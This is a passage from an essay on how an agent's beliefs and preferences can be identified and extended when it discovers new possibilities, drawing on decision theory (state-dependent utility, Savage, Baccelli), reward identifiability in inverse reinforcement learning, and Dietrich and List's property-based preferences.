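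Critics object that an agent has no basis for assigning a probability to "something else". De Canson replies that it sometimes has a very good one. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book probably isn't an ordinary novel, and a physicist who knows how many theories have failed may expect the current ones to fail too. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the agent can grasp "something else", since that seems to require grasping everything there is to choose from. Even if de Canson is right, an option's survival may be of little use to an agent like the temperature agent, which can't tell which quantum states count as 20 degrees.

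Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages. The agent first revises its awareness, which includes deciding which of its new propositions to identify with which old ones. Only then does it extend its beliefs, and a reformulated ratio rule can guide that extension. The guest in the singer case might carry over the comparison between the landlord and Bob, and the person in the coin case might carry over the comparison between heads and tails. The rule then gives the right answer in both cases. So the agent partly decides whether an option survives. Roussos proposes that it decide conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of its possibilities that the discovery has not disturbed. He presents this as a partial proposal and works it out only for a special case.

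Roussos's order of work seems the most useful for someone who has to say what an agent now prefers. De Canson's space guarantees that old options survive, but the agent may be unable to recognise them. Steele and Stefánsson explain why the ratio rule fails but don't offer a replacement. Romanovskiy also accepts that the rule has exceptions, but argues that it can still serve as a step in a general procedure. The tenant and coin examples suggest that one has to match the old propositions to the new ones before applying the rule.

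### From beliefs to preferences

Mahtani's argument is about beliefs, and extending it to preferences is a natural inference. Surprise can reveal what someone believes, dismay and relief can reveal what they want, and choices can reveal either.

Suppose two travellers have the same old utilities, and neither has ever thought of a bus being abandoned. We offer each of them a choice between being a little late for certain and an even chance of arriving early or being stranded. Being a little late has utility −1 and arriving early has 1, so a traveller who is indifferent values being stranded at −3, which is also the value at which taking the bus and walking tie. If one traveller accepts the gamble and the other refuses, they should make different choices about the bus, even though their old rankings were the same. On the representational reading, these dispositions were part of the pattern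 all along, and the old utility function summarised only some of it. On the realist reading, the travellers may have had different desires that they had never had reason to notice.

A vaguer attitude can also help. If de Canson is right, a traveller who has never thought of being stranded may still dread "something else going wrong" on the bus. If the traveller then divides this into being stranded and everything else that might go wrong, the old dread limits the new utilities but doesn't determine them. Jeffrey's formula fixes only their average, as it did for the quantum states at 20 degrees.

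The corridor agent is in the same position as the guest. In the four-location corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, just as Bob and the tenant were the same person. To find out which the agent wanted, we could ask it, before it learns the truth, what it would do in a longer corridor. A person would probably have an answer, and so might a model like Gemma, but de Blanc's agent, with its fixed list of four utilities, would not. So whether there is an existing attitude to discover depends on how the agent produces its preferences and whether we can describe the new possibility to it in terms it already has.

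Preferences may be harder to recover than beliefs. The friend's astonishment makes sense given what they know about the flat, and anyone with the same knowledge could predict it. We could similarly predict the attitude of a traveller who dislikes being stranded only because it means missing an appointment. But if the new possibility matters for its own sake, the agent's old knowledge may not determine how much, and the attitude may form only when the agent first considers it. Mahtani's limits also matter more for preferences, because a transformative experience can change what a person wants as well as what they know. The temperature agent falls outside those limits if quantum states are a radically new concept for it, since nobody could have offered it a choice between them while it still thought in terms of atoms.

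The traveller is an easier case, but the form of the question still matters. The chance of being stranded is given in the gamble, so the answer depends only on how bad that would be. Refusing an ordinary bus ride is harder to interpret, because the traveller might dread being stranded or might think it happens often.

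## Separate what the agent wants from what it believes

Every choice between acts reflects both what the agent wants and what it believes, even when all the possibilities are familiar. To score an act, we multiply the utility of each possible consequence by the probability of the state in which it arises, then add the products. We can infer only these products from the agent's choices, so if we raise one factor and lower the other in proportion, the agent's behaviour stays the same.

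Savage's theorem avoids this problem by giving each consequence a single utility, whatever state it arises in. But £10 may be worth more to the traveller in heavy traffic, when it could go towards a taxi, than in light traffic. Decision theorists call such utility state-dependent.

### Two descriptions of one traveller

Start with an agent whose preferences fit a probability function p and a utility function u, and suppose p gives every state some probability. Choose any other probability function q that also does so. Now multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), and call the result uₛ. Then

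Σ q(s) · uₛ(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Every act keeps its old score. We therefore can't use the agent's choices to distinguish p and u from q and uₛ, even if we include choices it will never face.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a small example. For any two prizes, an agent is indifferent between getting x if an event occurs and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it occurs and x if it doesn't. The usual conclusion is that the agent gives the event a probability of one half. But its choices fit a probability of one third equally well, if we multiply utilities by 3/2 where the event occurs and by 3/4 where it doesn't. With heavy traffic as the event, the traveller's choice between the bus and walking looks like this:

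| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even description: probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Bus | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Uneven description: probability** | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Bus | −3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Walk | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

On the uneven description, the traveller thinks light traffic is twice as likely as heavy traffic, but cares twice as much about what happens in heavy traffic. Savage's axioms allow this. They require the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and multiplying the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change that order.

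*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that this greatly weakens the claim that bets reveal beliefs. We could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, for instance that all states are equally likely, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities. We can't even be sure which states an agent thinks possible, because it will ignore a state it considers likely if it doesn't care what happens there. We can infer more about its utilities. Within any state that affects the agent's choices, the utility of Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from that of Amsterdam to that of Cardiff. The choices leave open only how much the utilities in that state count compared with those in another.

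Comparing bets on traffic with bets on a fair coin doesn't reveal the traveller's beliefs either. Suppose that utility equals the amount of money on the even description. A £10 prize on heavy traffic and a £10 prize on heads then both score 5. On the uneven description, £10 is worth 15 in heavy traffic and 7.5 in light traffic, with a probability-weighted average of 10, so the prize on heads still scores 5. The philosopher Frank Ramsey began instead from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli replies that this gives us a probability of one half only if we also assume that prizes are worth the same whether or not the event occurs, which is the assumption in doubt.

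The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that an agent's apparent beliefs can depend on the currency of the bets. Baccelli reduces their example to two exchange rates. Suppose a dollar buys one euro if an event occurs and half a euro if it doesn't, and the agent is indifferent between $10 if it occurs and $10 if it doesn't. A theorist who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the agent infers a probability of one half. In euros, the same bets pay €10 if the event occurs and €5 if it doesn't, so a theorist who makes that assumption about euros infers a probability of one third. Both theorists have observed the same choices, which give no reason to prefer either currency.

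### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The best-known case comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) adds that Smith might be a surgeon, which would explain why his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out what he believes.

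If she lives, money is worth its face value to Smith. Baccelli considers four ways in which his attitude to money might change if she dies:

| If she dies, Smith would be | Utility of x then | His probability of success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | 1/2 | which event is likelier depends on the prize |
| ascetic | −x | 2/3 | failure is less likely than an impossible event |
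| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | failure is impossible |
| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | success is twice as likely as failure |

The cautious Smith gives a probability of 0.1 to an event that can occur only with success. When the prize is $100, he would rather bet on that event than on failure, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. When the prize is $9, he would rather bet on failure, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. This violates Savage's axiom that changing the prize should not change which event an agent prefers to bet on. The ascetic Smith violates the axiom that a better consequence must be better in every state. In both cases, the theorist can at least see from Smith's choices that something is wrong. The devastated and downhearted Smiths satisfy every axiom, so the theorist sees nothing wrong and may tell Mrs Smith that her husband is more hopeful than he is.

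Savage's answer was to redescribe the consequences, so that Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded" rather than just $50. Each of these can have one utility that doesn't vary with the state. Baccelli thinks the drawbacks are too great. Savage's theorem needs preferences over all acts, and these now include one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of dealing with such incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. Baccelli also objects that redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists find it useful to assume that the value of money depends on health.

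Redescription causes another problem when an agent's ontology changes. If every consequence mentions its state, a new state brings only new consequences. "£10 and the bus has been abandoned" wasn't on the traveller's old list of consequences, so no old utility applies to it. The assumption that money is worth the same in every state at least gave us a utility for £10 in the new state, even if it was the wrong one.

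### A third state

As long as the traveller only learns which of the old states is actual, it doesn't matter which description we use. If the traveller learns that the state lies in some set E, conditionalisation divides the remaining probabilities by p(E) on the even description and by q(E) on the uneven one. The products of probability and utility were equal beforehand, so every score on the uneven description is now p(E)/q(E) times the score on the even one, which leaves their order the same. The order is also the same on both descriptions after an unreliable traffic report, provided the report favours each state as strongly on one description as on the other.

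The two descriptions can diverge when the traveller discovers a new state. Suppose the traveller realises that the driver may abandon the bus and gives this a probability of 0.2. On both descriptions, the old probabilities shrink in proportion, as the ratio rule requires. We assume that money is worth the same in the new state as everywhere else on the even description, but as much as in heavy traffic on the uneven one, perhaps because a stranded traveller also needs a taxi.

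| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | Bus abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even description: probability** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Uneven description: probability** | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A prize of £10 in heavy traffic scores 4 on both descriptions. A prize of £15 if the driver abandons the bus scores 0.2 × 15 = 3 on the even description and 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 on the uneven one. So we expect the traveller to choose the £10 prize on the even description and the £15 prize on the uneven one. Bets that depend only on whether traffic is heavy or light score the same on both descriptions, so we could not have detected the disagreement from choices between them.

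The arithmetic is right, but the reversal depends on assuming that both descriptions give the new state a probability of 0.2 and that they assign different utilities to money there. The uneven description would rank every bet as the even one does if it gave the new state a probability of 1/7, or if it kept 0.2 but made £1 worth 1 there. In general, we can reach the same rankings of the new bets from either description by adjusting the new probability or the new utilities, but the descriptions differ in which ranking looks like leaving everything as it was.

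The two currencies show how a theorist could make these assumptions without noticing. Suppose the agent discovers a third possible exchange rate, at which a dollar again buys one euro, and gives it a probability of 0.2. A theorist who works in dollars keeps assuming that a dollar is always worth the same, and one who works in euros keeps assuming this of the euro. They arrive at the numbers in the table, where a dollar in the new state is worth 1 for the first theorist and 1.5 for the second. They would agree only if a dollar bought two thirds of a euro in that state. Each has extended a description that fitted all the old choices in the simplest way.

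In their theorem for new consequences, Karni and Vierø make the same choice as the theorist who assumes constant utilities, because their axioms lead to one utility function that applies in every state. On the representational reading, this choice is a convention that is harmless while the list of states stays the same but affects the forecast once the list grows.

One new bet would be enough to decide between the two forecasts. On the even description, the traveller is indifferent between £10 in heavy traffic and £20 if the driver abandons the bus. On the uneven one, about £13.33 is enough to match the £10. But we couldn't tell from an answer of £13.33 whether the traveller thinks abandonment likely or would badly need the money if it happened. The bet gives us only the product of probability and utility for the new state, so we still have to separate the two.

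### Ways to tell beliefs from utilities

Anyone who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to separate wants from beliefs. As Baccelli explains, some theorists assign a single value to each pair of state and consequence, without dividing it into a probability and a utility. This suits the representational reading and needs weaker axioms than Savage's. But it doesn't help Mrs Smith, who wants to know her husband's opinion rather than predict his bets. It also helps little when the agent's ontology changes. If the bus company publishes figures on abandoned buses, they bear on the traveller's probability but not on the value of money to someone who is stranded, so we can't use them until we have separated the probability from the value.

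The economist Jacques Drèze found a way to separate them in 1961, for agents who can influence which state occurs. Take an archer who bets on hitting a target and can aim so that the chance of a hit is either 1/2 or 3/4. Suppose we try to redescribe him by multiplying his probabilities of a hit and a miss by numbers h and m, and dividing the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. With the first aim this requires

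h/2 + m/2 = 1,

which has many solutions, including h = 2/3 and m = 4/3. These are the numbers that turn the even description into the uneven one. With the other aim we also need

3h/4 + m/4 = 1,

and now the only solution is h = m = 1. The uneven description would give the second aim probabilities that add up to 5/6.

Baccelli proves the general result that, with n possible states, we can identify the agent's probabilities if its influence gives rise to n sets of probabilities, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that the agent loses no more utility from using this influence in one case than in another, and that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on which act the agent chose. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli shows why the last assumption matters. If probabilities and utilities can both vary with the act, the variations may cancel out and have no effect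 on the agent's choices.

This method works only for states whose probabilities the agent can change. It can't reveal what Smith believes, because he has no influence on his wife's operation. Suppose the archer discovers that the string may break, with probability 0.2 however he aims. His choices still show that prizes after a hit and after a miss need the same scale, but they don't constrain the scale for prizes after the string breaks. An ontology change is likely to produce this situation, because an agent that has just discovered a possibility may not know how to influence it.

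Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead ask the agent to rank hypothetical lotteries. To value an ordinary bet that pays $50 if the operation succeeds, Smith has to judge how likely success is. A hypothetical lottery specifies the probabilities, such as a 50% chance of "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and a 50% chance of "$0 and the operation has failed". Smith can therefore set his own beliefs aside, and his ranking of such lotteries reveals his utilities in each state. Dividing these utilities out of the values he places on ordinary bets leaves his beliefs. For example, the downhearted Smith values a bet on success twice as much as the same bet on failure. His ranking of the lotteries shows that money is worth twice as much to him after a success, so he must think the two outcomes equally likely.

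*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* generalises this result. It again requires two rankings that agree within each state, one of acts and one of lotteries over prizes in given states. According to Baccelli, the method gives a partial answer even for the devastated Smith. It can't establish how likely he thinks failure is, but it can show that he ignores failure because nothing would matter to him then, and not necessarily because he thinks it impossible.

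A drawback of this method is that nobody can choose between some of these lotteries. If Smith prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" for certain to "$0 and the operation has failed" for certain, he is comparing a situation in which his wife's survival is already settled with one in which her death is, and no one could offer him that choice. The method therefore needs preferences that go beyond dispositions to choose, and Baccelli argues that any complete solution will need them if the agent can't influence the states. This is awkward for the behavioural account of preferences, but a theorist who treats preferences as mental attitudes and utilities as a summary of them can accept it.

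We could also ask Smith what he believes. Baccelli mentions that Karni and Schmeidler have considered admitting verbal reports as evidence, and that the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks only such reports can reveal true probabilities. Economists prefer bets because they want the beliefs that people act on, which may differ from the ones they report. For example, the language models that Yamin and colleagues studied couldn't accurately report how heavily they weighed different errors. Still, asking would often settle the traveller's case. If he says "I'd need the money for a taxi", he gives us a reason to prefer the uneven description, which no bet could do.

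Baccelli adds a remedy for agents who don't maximise expected utility. Under a rival theory, maxmin expected utility, an agent has several probability functions and scores each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose the traveller thinks the probability of heavy traffic could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. A bet on heavy traffic and a bet on light traffic then each get a weight of 1/4, because the traveller uses a different probability function for each. This variation helps separate what the traveller wants from what they believe, as the archer's two aims did, although the traveller has no influence on the traffic.

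An agent's beliefs can therefore be easier to identify when it departs from the standard theory. But the method fails for agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, and it works fully for other agents only if their probability functions are varied enough. It also assumes that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the act. A set of probability functions inferred from choices may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a state of belief, so the method may not fully separate what the agent wants from what it believes. Baccelli calls it a methodological failure that we can't tell whether choices reveal an agent's beliefs without first knowing something about those beliefs.

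### Why a realist counts two psychologies

A constructivist can treat the even and uneven descriptions as two notations for one ranking, but Elliott thinks a realist can't. His test allows us to change the numbers for utilities as long as each new number depends only on the old one. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows why the uneven description fails this test. £10 has a utility of 10 in both kinds of traffic on the even description, but 15 in heavy traffic and 7.5 in light traffic on the uneven one. No rule that depends only on the old number can turn 10 into both 15 and 7.5.

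The paper also points out that a theory with state-dependent utilities allows patterns of preference that expected utility theory forbids. Someone might prefer an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. If we write acts as pairs, with the result in rain first, this person may rank (umbrella, sunglasses) at the top and (sunglasses, umbrella) at the bottom, with (umbrella, umbrella) and (sunglasses, sunglasses) tied in between. Ordinary expected utility theory corresponds to the special case of the larger theory in which each consequence has the same utility in every state, and the uneven description falls outside that case. According to Elliott's appendix, the result assumes the natural way of matching consequences in one theory to pairs of consequence and state in the other. Artificial matchings could avoid the result, but it is hard to see what they would mean.

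So a realist should say that a traveller who values money equally in all traffic and a traveller who needs it more in heavy traffic have different minds, even if they make the same choices. If we could inspect the inside of a machine, we could look for this difference. Suppose we set its stored probability of heavy traffic to 1/2. A machine that values money equally in all traffic will behave as before, because its stored probability was already 1/2. A machine that values money more in heavy traffic will start to prefer bets on heavy traffic, because it now gives that state more probability while its utilities there stay high.

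This gives the realist an advantage at an ontology change. There is a fact about which description is true of the machine, and we may be able to use it to predict how much the machine will care about prizes in the new state. But a machine that stores 15 and 7.5 for £10 in the two old states might store no number for a third. The realist then knows what the machine wanted and believed before the discovery, but still needs a reason for choosing the new number.

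### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where AI researchers try to infer what an agent wants from how it acts. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when action a takes it from state s of its environment to state s′. It tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions fit the same behaviour.

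How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward function depends on how the agent chooses. If it always takes the best action, we learn which action is best, but not by how much. We learn much more if it sometimes takes worse actions, with probabilities that fall exponentially as their long-run value falls. If we also know the discount factor γ and how sharply the probabilities fall, its behaviour determines its reward function, except for two kinds of change that leave the behaviour the same.

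One way to change an agent's reward without changing its behaviour is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. We assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added, so only the starting state's Φ remains in the discounted total, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore makes no difference to the agent's behaviour, even if the environment later responds differently to its actions.

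The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to result A or result B with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe action with a reward of 3. The risky action has an average reward of 4 if both results give 4, or if A gives 10 and B gives −2. Agents with these two reward functions behave identically. But if the environment changes so that A has a probability of 0.2, the first agent's average stays at 4, while the second's falls to (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −2) = 0.4, so the second agent now prefers the safe action. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give the action any average reward.

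This resembles the uneven description, except that the theorems assume the agent's beliefs about its environment are known and correct. The reward is still uncertain because the agent never gets to choose between A and B directly. Savage's agent ranks every possible act, including bets on A alone, so known beliefs would settle its relative utilities. An observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the rewards of a learning agent faces both problems.

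Observing the agent in several environments helps, for much the same reason that the archer's two aims did. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine, up to a constant, a reward that depends on the state and action. Skalse and Alessandro Abate later extended the analysis to agents that don't discount the future at a constant rate, as people often don't. They found that such agents' behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward even to identify the best course of action.

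These results concern environments whose probabilities change while the set of states stays the same. If an ontology change adds a state that no old action could reach, the agent's old behaviour does not constrain the reward for reaching it, unless we assume the reward depends on features the new state shares with old ones.

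## Rank new options by the agent's reasons

People usually want things for their properties. If someone says they chose teaching over banking because teaching contributes to society, we also learn something about how they would judge nursing. We would learn very little if they said only that they preferred teaching. So if an agent's preferences depend on properties, a new option might be ranked by the properties it shares with old ones.

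The economist Kelvin Lancaster built a version of this idea into consumer theory in 1966. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) generalize it to any options.

### Properties and the weighing relation

The theory starts from a set X of mutually exclusive options and leaves uncertainty aside. A property is a feature that an option has or lacks. When an agent forms a preference, it considers only some properties, and the set M of these properties is its motivational state. M can change. For example, a person who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food for its healthiness and stop caring whether it tastes rich. A full description of an agent therefore needs a family of preference orders, one for each possible motivational state.

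Dietrich and List call such a family property-based if a single ranking of combinations of properties, the weighing relation ≥, generates all of it. For all options x and y and every possible state M,

x is at least as good as y in M exactly when {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

To compare two options, we list the properties of each that currently motivate the agent and see which list ranks higher under the weighing relation. This relation stays the same when M changes.

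In their example, an agent chooses between four cakes, and the only properties that can motivate it are sweetness (S) and healthiness (H). Its weighing relation is {S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅, where ∅ is the empty combination. This produces four rankings:

| What motivates the agent | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
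| Sweetness only | the two sweet cakes tie, above the two plain ones |
| Health only | the two healthy cakes tie, above the two unhealthy ones |
| Neither | all four tie |

This is a strong restriction. There are 75 ways to rank four cakes if we allow ties, so there are more than 31 million ways to assign a ranking to each of the four motivational states. Only 75 of those assignments come from a weighing relation.

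### Two axioms and a theorem

Two axioms connect motivating properties to preferences:

- Only motivating properties matter. If {P in M : x has P} = {P in M : y has P}, the agent is indifferent between x and y in M.
- Adding properties that neither option has changes nothing. If M′ contains everything in M, and neither x nor y has any of the additional properties, then x is at least as good as y in M′ exactly when it is in M.

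The theorem also requires that if M₁ and M₂ are possible motivational states, the set of properties they share is a possible motivational state too. Given this condition, an agent's family of preference orders satisfies both axioms if and only if it is property-based.

The proof defines the weighing relation from the preferences. One combination ranks at least as high as another if, in some state, an option that presents the first is at least as good as an option that presents the second. A different pair of options, in a different state, might give the opposite ranking. To rule this out, we shrink both states to the properties they share. By the second axiom, this doesn't change the preferences, because the options have no motivating properties outside the shared set. In the shrunken state, corresponding options in the two pairs have the same motivating properties, so by the first axiom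 we can swap one pair for the other.

The argument fails if the shared set isn't a possible state. For example, an agent might always attend to sweetness, along with health, price or both, and have three cakes to compare: one sweet and healthy, one sweet and cheap, and one with none of these properties. When it attends to sweetness and health, sweetness is the only property it considers that the cheap cake has, and it may prefer that cake to the third. When it attends to sweetness and price, sweetness is the only property it considers that the healthy cake has, but it may prefer the third cake. These preferences can satisfy both axioms, but no weighing relation can rank {S}, the set containing only sweetness, both above and below the empty set ∅.

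The weighing relation is unique wherever it affects preferences. Two weighing relations generate the same family exactly when they agree on every pair of combinations that the agent's options present together in some possible state. In the cake example, they must agree on every pair, because the four cakes present all four combinations when both properties motivate the agent. But the relation only orders the combinations, so it ranks {H} above {S} without measuring by how much. In a 2023 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz called the theory a rebranded and more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory. The latter computes an option's utility from its scores on several attributes, whereas the cake agent has no such scores.

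### A fifth cake

Suppose the agent cares about both sweetness and health and finds a sweet, healthy carrot cake. By the first axiom, the carrot cake ties with the old sweet, healthy cake and ranks above the other three. If the agent's preferences also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the carrot cake has the same utility as the cake it ties with.

The theory can also use the weighing relation to rank a cake unlike any of the old ones, which a list of past preferences could not do. Suppose the agent has never encountered the plain unhealthy cake, but we have seen the agent rank the other three in different motivational states. When only sweetness motivated the agent, the plain healthy cake presented the empty combination and ranked below the sweet cakes, so {S} > ∅. The same relation holds when sweetness and healthiness both motivate the agent. The plain unhealthy cake then presents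 the empty combination, so it ranks below the sweet unhealthy cake, which was previously at the bottom.

Suppose the agent discovers a vegan cake that is also sweet and healthy, and being vegan begins to motivate the agent. None of the old cakes is vegan, so by the second axiom they keep their order. But the weighing relation does not yet rank {S, H, vegan} against anything. As with Dublin among the three holidays, the axioms allow the new cake to take any of the nine possible positions in the ranking.

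A stronger version of the second axiom would help a little. It requires an agent's preference between two options to stay the same when the agent starts to care about a property that both have or both lack. If every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, this is equivalent to the agent having a weighing relation in which adding the same properties to two combinations never changes their order. The agent would then prefer a healthy vegan cake to a sweet vegan one, because it already ranks {H} above {S}. But we still couldn't compare either with the old cakes. Dietrich and List do not impose the stronger axiom in general, because properties may interact. Someone who usually prefers sweet cakes to plain ones may prefer the plain one when both contain cheese.

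Without the stronger axiom, whether the agent must keep its ranking of the old cakes depends on how we describe the discovery. If the new motivating property is "vegan", no old cake has it, and the old ranking stands. But if the property is "contains eggs", every old cake has it, so the second axiom doesn't apply and the agent could reverse its ranking of the old cakes without violating either axiom. This matters for ontology changes because a new theory of matter applies to familiar objects as much as to new ones.

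The mechanism therefore extends an agent's preferences to a new option if and only if the weighing relation already ranks that option's combination of motivating properties. If being stranded on an abandoned bus matters to the traveller only because it means arriving very late, it has the same utility as arriving very late, which is −2. The bus then scores −0.4 + (0.2 × −2) = −0.8, which is better than walking's −1. But if the traveller also minds being left alone on a dark road, and no old outcome had that property, the utility of being stranded is still undetermined.

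### The agent's options and the modeller's

On the thinnest interpretation that Dietrich and List consider, the weighing relation describes the agent's dispositions. If {H} ranks above {S}, the agent is disposed to prefer an option whose only motivating property is health to one whose only motivating property is sweetness. The agent has its whole family of preference orders at once, in the sense that it is disposed to have each of them in the corresponding state, although only one is active at a time. On a richer interpretation, the weighing relation consists of judgements that one combination of properties is better than another. Neither interpretation requires the agent to have conscious access to the relation.

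Many economists would rather keep preferences fixed and explain apparent changes by new information. Dietrich and List consider doing this by giving the agent preferences over much more detailed outcomes, so that a cake becomes a lottery over the many ways it might turn out. They object that the agent would have to assign a positive probability to every relevant outcome from the start, so it could never have been unaware of any of them. It would also need beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of possibilities.

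They prefer a "double-ontology" restatement, which separates the modeller's options from the agent's. The modeller has a fixed set of objective options. In each context C, a perception function p turns an objective option x into the option p(x) that the agent perceives, and

x is at least as good as y in C exactly when p(x) ≥ p(y).

The relation ≥ now represents stable preferences over perceived options. For example, someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same thing will be indifferent between them. If they learn to tell the two apart, they may prefer one, although their underlying preferences haven't changed. In property-based preferences, the perceived option is the combination of motivating properties that the objective option has. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide whether this restatement or the original version describes agents better.

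The restatement describes an ontological crisis clearly. The temperature agent used to perceive an arrangement of matter as "20 degrees", and after adopting quantum physics it perceives the same arrangement as a combination of quantum properties. If "20 degrees" is still the only property that motivates it, its old preferences apply. If it now perceives only combinations that ≥ has never ranked, its underlying preferences are unchanged but give it no guidance. The restatement also assumes that the modeller has a list of objective options covering the situation before and after the change. To compare "20 degrees" with its quantum counterparts, the modeller has to know which arrangements the agent perceived in each way. That knowledge is much of what de Blanc's map was meant to supply.

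### Predicting choices in new contexts

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, use the theory to predict choices. Standard choice theory can hardly do this when the options are genuinely new. In their version, the properties that motivate an agent may depend on the context, and some properties concern the relation between an option and its context. For example, a polite guest may decline an apple because it is the last one in the basket, but take the same apple from a fuller basket.

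They call a rule for what motivates the agent in each context, together with a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, a reasons structure. From a reasons structure that explains the observed choices, they derive three ways of predicting others:

| Prediction | Where it applies | What guarantees that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | contexts that offer the same combinations of all potentially relevant properties as an observed context | some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, old and new |
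| Semi-courageous | contexts with the same general features as an observed one, where the options look to the agent like those in some observed context | the reasons structure that explains the old choices can be extended to the new ones |
| Courageous | as above, but only the general features that affect what motivates the agent have to match | as above, and no further features turn out to affect what motivates it |

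One of their characters, Bonnie, always takes the largest fruit. Suppose we have watched her choose between apples and bananas and now offer her a small mango and a big papaya. If we count the kind of fruit as potentially relevant, the cautious method gives no prediction. On the semi-courageous method, she sees only "small" and "big", as she has before, so we expect her to take the papaya, provided nothing else about the context has changed.

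In all three methods, the options must look to the agent like a set it has already faced. Dietrich and List mention a more general method that makes a prediction whenever the agent ranks one of the combinations on offer above the others. But even this method needs a ranking that covers the new combination. They also note that the guarantees are more plausible if the observed contexts are a large and representative sample. If none of them included luxury goods, for example, we can't tell how luxury goods would affect what motivates the agent. An agent's choices before an ontology change are a poor sample for the same reason.

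### Properties that fit any behaviour

One possible objection is that, with enough freedom to choose the properties, we could give a reason-based explanation of any pattern of choices, however erratic. Dietrich and List show that this is true. For each option x and context K, we can define the property of being option x in context K. We can then say that the agent chose x over y in K because it preferred "x in K" to "y in K".

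They reply that the standard theory has the same weakness. If someone chooses an apple over a banana on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, we can call the fruits "apple on Monday", "apple on Tuesday" and so on, and no two choices will ever conflict. Both theories can be tested only together with an assumption about how to describe the options. Similarly, when Mercury departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, some astronomers defended the theory by postulating another planet. A modest assumption is enough to make the reason-based theory testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, it can't sort its options into more than eight levels of preference.

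The reply is convincing as a defence of the theory's status. Another reason not to use such specific properties for new options is that they fit every past choice and predict nothing. "Being the vegan cake in this shop" is a new property, so no old ranking covers it. To predict choices, we need properties that old and new options share, and past choices may not determine which shared properties to use. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, describe a voter who picks an experienced candidate in one election and a young one in another, when every candidate is experienced or young but not both. In the first election, the voter may have wanted experience or wanted to avoid youth. Both explanations imply the same choices among the existing candidates, but they differ on how the voter would judge a new candidate who is both young and experienced.

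De Blanc's corridor has the same structure, because "right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same location before the discovery and different locations after it. If only "right end" motivates the agent, then under the theory it goes to location 5. If both properties do, the old weighing relation ranked them only together, so it doesn't rank a location with one property against a location with the other. To choose between explanations that fit the same choices, Dietrich and List again recommend using evidence other than choices, as well as simplicity.

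### A summary of choices or a structure in the mind

One can build a weighing relation from choices alone. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List count a property as motivating, roughly, if its presence or absence makes a difference to what the agent chooses in contexts of the same kind. They then derive the ranking of combinations from the same choices. A weighing relation built this way summarizes the agent's choices, as a utility function does on the representational reading. But the method doesn't always work. For the voter, it counts both experience and youth as motivating in both elections, and no ranking of the resulting combinations fits both votes.

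With a machine, we could adapt the test for a stored utility function. Suppose we find what seems to be a stored ranking of combinations and swap {H} with {S}. If the machine uses this ranking, it should now rank every cake it classifies as only healthy below every cake it classifies as only sweet, including cakes it hasn't encountered before.

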